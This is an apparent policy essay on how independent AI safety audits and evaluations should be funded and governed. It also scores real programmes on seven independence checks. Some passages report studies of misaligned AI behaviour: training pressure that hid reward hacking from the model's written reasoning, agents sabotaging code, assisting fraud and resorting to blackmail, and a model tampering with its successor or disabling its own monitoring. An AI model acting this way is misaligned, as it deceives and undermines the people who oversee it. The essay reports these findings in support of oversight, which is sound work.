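*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an audit would have to involve before outsiders could rely on it. It defines four levels of assurance, and the independence rules get stricter at each of the first three.

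At the first level, a team spends a few weeks auditing one system and takes much of what the company says on trust. The team must disclose its conflicts of interest. At the second level, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence. They must have several sources of income and wait between working for the company and auditing it. Audits at the third level last for years and cover almost everything the company does. Someone other than the company must pay for them, and an oversight body sees the full reports. The fourth level is meant to catch even a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

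Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A developer's smallest payment to the pooled fund, about $10 million, could cover up to ten second-level audits. Large developers can't plausibly object to the cost, although smaller ones might.

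Companies might also object that deep access could expose trade secrets or let somebody steal a model, and that audits could delay releases. These concerns are reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues answer them with secure rooms, monitored devices and confidentiality agreements of the kind companies already use in mergers. The greater difficulty is that the third level barely exists yet. Brundage and colleagues thought it might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

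The paper lists insurers, a pool run by a regulator, customers in high-risk industries and an industry levy as possible sources of funding, but recommends none of them because the evidence is thin. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's incentive depends on the losses it has to cover, and a catastrophe that bankrupts the insurer costs it no more than one that is many times worse.

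Brundage and colleagues also show why rules borrowed from accountancy won't be enough. Financial auditors usually worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that worked only for six AI developers and charged them equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each. AI auditors will need either other kinds of client or funding from somebody else.

Several contributors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for audits. According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees who Brundage said "know where the bodies are buried". Brundage and these contributors would gain from a larger market for audits, which is a reason to check the cost estimates against real contracts once there are some.

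| Proposal | Who would run it | Cost to a large developer | Who picks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | A federal body that oversees private auditors | An opt-in fee, which would have to cover at least the price of the audits | The clearinghouse |
| Pooled fund | An independent nonprofit | 0.05% of AI capital spending, or about $10 million to $50 million | The fund |
| Assurance levels | Private auditors, with a body to oversee them | From $300,000 for one basic audit to several million dollars a year | Unsettled; at the third level the developer may not pay |

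### Political control

A public body can protect evaluators from companies, but they would then need protection from the government. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and that partisan influence on them is growing. It therefore proposes that private auditors do the technical work. But its proposed clearinghouse would still be a federal body, and an administration that controlled accreditation could exclude auditors it disliked.

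Some evaluators already have political opponents. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked several for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. The ties are real, and it is fair to ask about them, but it would be unfair for officials to use them as a pretext for refusing accreditation to an evaluator that had just published a critical report.

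The US government's own testing of AI models hasn't been reassuring on this point. In September 2026, a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced models. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected to a confidential process. Federal agencies were also being sued over the framework, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Secrecy would make abuse of the process hard to detect, though it doesn't prove that any has occurred.

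A government can also lose interest, as the EPA's shrinking share of the Health Effects Institute's budget suggests. Money from a levy set by law is safer than an annual grant, though a later government can still change the law.

No design removes politics altogether, but some leave officials with less to decide. BP's programme split board appointments between BP and an alliance of five states, so no single government controlled the board. A clearinghouse could similarly have several bodies appoint its board for long, staggered terms. It could also publish its accreditation criteria and hold its lotteries in public.

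### What developers have agreed to

Nobody appears to have adopted the clearinghouse or the pooled fund. The assurance levels have had a little more success, since Brundage and colleagues think some recent assessments reach the lowest one.

Companies have promised to hire auditors themselves. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, each company should have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work, and a committee of independent directors should receive the results. The accord creates no legal requirement, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

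The six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't specify who may do the audits, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one could hire the firm that had helped design its controls. Schellman sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but anyone can see these omissions in the accord.

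Under the accord, the company chooses and presumably pays its auditor, as it does under the agreements that let evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues consider this a serious risk because auditors who compete for a company's business may end up approving whatever it does. They had hoped for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, hasn't asked for anything stronger. Its report on third-party assessments describes developers engaging outside assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Few organisations can do this work, as the report notes, though a pooled fund would be a good way to create more.

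Laws may eventually go further. In Europe, a code of practice under the AI Act already commits the companies that sign it to independent external evaluations, at least when they can find qualified assessors. Meta had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes provisions on independent verification.

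Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the draft as a sign of growing support for Fathom's plan. Fathom, a nonprofit that refuses corporate donations, wants the government to set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that opted in would get "legal clarity" in return.

Licensing would keep out the worst verifiers, but if verifiers compete for developers' business, developers can still favour the most lenient licensed ones. The legal benefit makes this problem more serious, because a weak audit could then help a company in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Fathom's plan would be considerably better if the licensing body also assigned verifiers to developers.

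### Terms for a stronger pledge

A developer that wanted to make a better promise wouldn't have to wait for Congress. It could combine the parts of these designs that worked:

- **A formula and a deposit.** The developer would pay a fixed share of its AI spending and keep three years of payments in a trust it can't withdraw from. At 0.05% of $100 billion, that means $50 million a year and a deposit of $150 million. If the developer stopped paying, researchers would have three years to find other money. Philip Morris's foundation had no such protection when its payments shrank.
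- **A board chosen by others.** BP's half of the appointments was too many. Universities, scientific academies and several governments could make all of them.
- **A duty to study the sponsor's own products.** The board would choose the questions, but the founding document should require some of the money to go to the hazards of models already in use.
- **A public record of contacts.** Anyone at the fund who discussed a study with the developer would have to log the conversation, which would have exposed the alcohol trial much earlier.
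- **Assigned evaluators.** The fund would decide who inspects the developer's models, and the developer would agree on the terms of access before it knew who was coming.
- **Support for a compulsory levy.** The developer would publicly back a law that makes its competitors pay at the same rate.

Much safety research helps every company, so a company might object that it would be paying for its rivals' benefit. At one dollar in 2,000 the sacrifice would be small, and the levy would end it by making rivals pay too.

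The promise of access is the hardest to secure. A company can give up control of money by putting it in a trust, but it can't give up control of a model it is still training and selling. It could agree to pay the fund a large penalty if it shut an evaluator out, but only a law could take away the option of refusing.

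## Scoring real programmes and what the score says about good faith

The table below applies the seven checks to five programmes. The Council for Tobacco Research is the known failure and the Health Effects Institute is the benchmark. The Anthropic Fellows Program is a fellowship that a developer runs itself, and Transluce is an evaluator that depends on donations. Transluce's marks are for its pilot at OpenAI.

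| Check | Council for Tobacco Research | Health Effects Institute | Alignment Project | Anthropic Fellows | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source of money | Fail: cigarette companies paid | Partial: industry gives under half overall, perhaps 70% for core work | Unknown: most amounts are secret | Fail: Anthropic pays | Partial: 38% from developers' staff, other donors' shares unknown |
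| 2. Agenda | Fail: companies and lawyers steered it | Partial: sponsors help shape the plan | Pass: AISI set the priorities | Fail: staff propose the projects | Partial: donors can't bar topics, but OpenAI limits what it can study |
| 3. Selection | Fail: companies picked the board | Pass: an independent committee chooses | Unknown: funders may score bids | Fail: Anthropic picks | Fail: OpenAI picked the evaluators |
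| 4. Access | Partial: cigarettes were on sale, company research was secret | Pass: it can inspect all the data | Unknown: no public terms | Unknown: no public terms | Fail: OpenAI rules on each new request |
| 5. Publication | Partial: most grantees could publish, one reported a threat | Pass: it publishes every final report | Unknown: terms vary by project | Unknown: no public terms | Partial: can't publish on internal-only models |
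| 6. Renewal | Fail: the Council could cut off grants | Partial: sponsors decide every five years | Fail: short grants, no next round set | Fail: four months, then perhaps a job | Fail: OpenAI can decline a second phase |
| 7. Personal stakes | Fail: some advisers held its grants | Partial: panels disclose, but no set point for stepping aside | Unknown: no public declarations | Fail: Anthropic staff supervise | Partial: shareholders step aside, no specific rule on job talks |

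An "unknown" counts as a fail, but the table lists the two separately because a sponsor can resolve an unknown by publishing a document.

The Council's marks draw on evidence that took decades to come out. In January 1954, a reader of the Frank Statement could have failed the Council on the first three checks and marked the other four as unknown. That would have been reason enough not to rely on the Council.

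The Health Effects Institute has four partials and no fails, and the partial on personal stakes looks the easiest to fix. Bak-Coleman cites a rule from two American heart associations that write guidelines for doctors. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on affected recommendations. A similar rule would let the institute's panels hear from people who know the industry without letting them vote on the conclusions.

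### Why not add up the marks?

Suppose a pass earns one point and a partial earns half. The Health Effects Institute gets 5 out of 7, which seems about right. But the Council gets 1 and the Anthropic fellowship gets 0, even though the Council's programme avoided studying tobacco smoke and the fellows have published research on harmful behaviour by AI models. The Alignment Project also gets 1, but could get as much as 6 if its unpublished terms are good.

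The marks aren't independent of each other. The fellowship's five fails all follow from Anthropic running the programme itself, so adding them up counts one fact five times.

A sum also lets passes on some checks make up for failing another. A programme could pass six checks but let the sponsor veto publication. If its researchers complete 100 studies, 30 of which find that the product is harmful, and the sponsor blocks 20 of those 30, the public sees 80 studies, of which only 10 (12.5%) report harm, rather than 30%. The six passes make this worse, because readers who see independent scientists, good data and a fair selection panel will trust the 80 studies more than they should.

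Bak-Coleman argues that nobody can measure independence in any absolute sense. A single number would make the judgement look more exact than it is, so it's better to ask which failure would let the sponsor control what the public learns. The answer depends on the programme's purpose, since a training scheme needs less independence than an outside check.

### From a score to a judgement about the company

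A programme's structure is evidence about its sponsor's motives if sincere companies choose good structures more often than stalling ones do. Bayes's rule gives the strength of that evidence. Here, a company "funds independently" if its programme has no failure that would let the company control the published findings.

Assume that 60% of sincere companies fund independently and that 20% of delaying companies do. Assume also that, before looking at the programme, we think a company is equally likely to be either. Then:

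- P(sincere, given a pass) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 75%
- P(sincere, given a fail) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

In a group of 200 companies, half of them sincere, 80 would pass and 120 would fail. Of those that pass, 60 would be sincere, compared with 40 of those that fail. A pass is therefore moderate evidence that a company is sincere and a fail is moderate evidence that it isn't, but neither is close to conclusive.

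These percentages are made up, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure them, because we rarely find out which companies were sincere. Real companies also don't divide neatly into two types. The example still helps show what the conclusion depends on.

How likely a company is to be sincere after a pass or a fail depends heavily on how likely it seemed beforehand. If its history suggests only a 10% chance that it is sincere, a pass raises this to 25% and a fail lowers it to about 5%. Philip Morris was in roughly this position when it launched its foundation in 2017, so critics who were not persuaded by the foundation's formal independence were not necessarily being unreasonable.

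Repeating the calculation for each check would overstate the evidence, because a company that hires one good lawyer to draft a charter might get several passes at once. In the example, a pass is three times as likely from a sincere company as from a delaying one. Seven independent passes would multiply to odds of 2,187 to 1, or near certainty, but seven passes that share a cause are much weaker evidence.

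### When independence is cheap to imitate

The 20% figure for delaying companies matters most. A company that already suspects its product is dangerous has more to fear from independent researchers than one that honestly doesn't know, so it should be less willing to pay for them. If funding independent researchers becomes cheap, more delaying companies will do it, and the figure will rise. The table varies this figure while keeping the figure for sincere companies at 60% and the starting odds even.

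| Delaying companies that fund independently | Chance of sincerity after a pass | Chance of sincerity after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 30% |
| 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, paying for the research no longer distinguishes one kind of company from the other, so we can't infer motives from the test. The research may still be excellent, and the public should still want it.

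A company risks little by giving researchers independence when their research can't hurt it, as with much of the work on solutions that the Alignment Project funds, or when it can ignore their findings.

A stricter test would pass a company only if it also pays independent researchers to look for faults in products it already sells. Perhaps 50% of sincere companies would do this, and 5% of delaying ones. A pass would then raise the chance that a company is sincere from 50% to 91%. More sincere companies would fail, but that does little harm if the public treats a fail as a reason to ask questions rather than as proof of bad faith.

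### Independent research that changes nothing

In the first example, 20 of the 80 companies that pass are stalling. They pay for honest research, leave the researchers alone and carry on as before.

AI companies have room to do this. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, reviewed 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 211 findings that a model or developer might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

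The 86% is probably too high an estimate of how often companies do nothing. The Belfer Center counted a response only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding, so a company that quietly fixed a fault would count as unresponsive. But outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, and a company that wants credit for listening could easily publish a list of what it changed and why.

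These figures show that a developer could fairly easily fund evaluations to delay regulation, though they don't show that developers are doing so. A developer could welcome every evaluator, cite the number of evaluations whenever a politician proposed a law, and leave the findings unaddressed.

### Candid research from dependent researchers

The opposite mistake is to dismiss good research because its authors depend on the sponsor. Company staff would fail almost every check, yet they sometimes publish findings their employer might prefer to keep private.

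Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives one example. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google examined a small training run that had put pressure on the written reasoning itself. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

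The training had made the shortcuts harder to see but no less common. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning was probably the cause. This is a useful warning to every developer, and it came from researchers paid by Google.

The admission didn't hurt Google much, though. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the result concerned a training method and revealed no fault in a product on sale. It would be stronger evidence of good faith if Google had published a result that forced it to postpone a launch.

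The fellowship that scored zero has produced research closer to the products. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) describes four more ways leading models went wrong when they acted as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The work came partly out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and two of the five authors work for Anthropic. It follows earlier experiments in which models, including Anthropic's Claude, resorted to blackmail.

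Results that embarrass the company publishing them are credible, for the same reason as a drug company's trial that finds its drug doesn't work. But a company can publish nine such papers and withhold a tenth, and the nine will make it look as though it withheld nothing. Candid papers are therefore good evidence about the models, but much weaker evidence that the company would publish whatever its researchers found.

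### Is money the wrong thing to look at?

Some people who evaluate AI systems would say the seven checks put too much weight on who pays. A well-funded outsider is useless without both access to the system and the knowledge to test it for the danger.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for access. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model in use inside the company might tamper with its own successor long before the public sees either model. The risk also depends on things that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company monitors every place the model runs. Apollo wants this access for itself, but its argument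 doesn't depend on who makes it.

A example with made-up numbers illustrates the strength of the argument. Suppose a model has a serious fault. An independent outsider with public access has a 20% chance of finding it and will always report it. An embedded evaluator who fears losing access has an 80% chance of finding it but reports only half of what they find. The public then has a 20% chance of hearing about the fault from the outsider and a 40% chance of hearing about it from the embedded evaluator. The outsider is more likely to inform the public only if the embedded evaluator withholds more than three-quarters of their findings.

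The public can have both access and independence. An embedded evaluator with secure funding and a firm right to publish would report the fault 80% of the time, twice as often as the timid one. If the public did have to choose, it should often choose access, which is already one of the seven checks.

Access also helps the public only if the evaluator can share what it learns. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment illustrate the claim in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*.

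Cotra (2026) makes the argument about expertise in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra worries that it is premature to talk about auditing AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Even an auditor with fully independent funding would face this problem.

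This is true, but it seems to make funding more important. A sponsor has little room to influence a measurement that everyone makes in the same way, as Holman and Bruner's simulation showed. If evaluating AI still depends largely on judgement, it matters a great deal whose judgement the money supports. Cotra's own remedy is to make the evidence public so that others can examine it, which requires the freedom to publish covered by the fifth check.

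The objection is right on one point: none of the seven checks covers whether the company must act on the results. Suppose the ideal embedded evaluator finds and reports 80 of 100 serious faults, and the company acts on 14% of those, the share for which the Belfer Center found a documented response. Then about 11 faults get fixed. Raising that share to 50% would fix 40, a bigger gain than any improvement in the evaluator's funding could bring.

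But a binding commitment to act can't replace independent research, because somebody has to decide whether the condition for acting has been met. Without METR's review, Anthropic would have been the only judge of whether its July models had crossed its own early warning threshold.

### Three questions to ask alongside the checks

**Is the budget proportionate?** OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million. DIGIT, a technology news site, noted that the company was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion and questioned how serious such companies were. The grant was less than 0.001% of that valuation.

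A company's spending on building AI is a better yardstick than its valuation, which it can't spend. Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund into which leading developers would each pay at least about $10 million, slightly more than OpenAI's grant. OpenAI also pays for other safety research, including its own, so the grant is only part of its effort.

A large budget isn't enough either, as the tobacco industry's Council showed. The relevant amount is the company's spending on independent research into the hazards of its product.

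**Is there a deadline?** The Frank Statement promised research but gave no date by which the companies would act on it. A company can commit to making a decision by a set date, using whatever evidence exists, even though scientists can't promise an answer by then. Without such a date, the company can put off the decision indefinitely by saying, truthfully, that more research is needed.

Cheng points out that Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap has no goal for alignment. Outsiders therefore can't use the roadmap to hold the company to an alignment target. The omission doesn't mean Anthropic has neglected alignment, since the company does a lot of alignment research and the roadmap covers only "some" of its highest-priority goals.

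**What finding would stop the product?** When George Weissman promised that Philip Morris would "stop business tomorrow", he didn't specify what evidence of harm would be enough, so the company never had to admit that the evidence was sufficient.

AI developers have done somewhat better. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after their models misbehaved in 2026. Slower training sets a developer back against its competitors, so this is better evidence of good faith than another grant would be. But the companies decided for themselves, after the incidents, how much to slow down and for how long.

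A good answer would name the test, the result that would trigger action, the people who would judge the result, and what the company would then stop doing. For example, a developer could promise to suspend a model if evaluators it hadn't chosen found that the model disabled its own monitoring in more than one in 1,000 trials. The right threshold is debatable, but the company should commit to one before it sees the results.

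It also matters who can change the answer. A review reported in Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, since early ones were partly guesswork, but it should announce and explain the change well before releasing a model that would have failed under the old rule.
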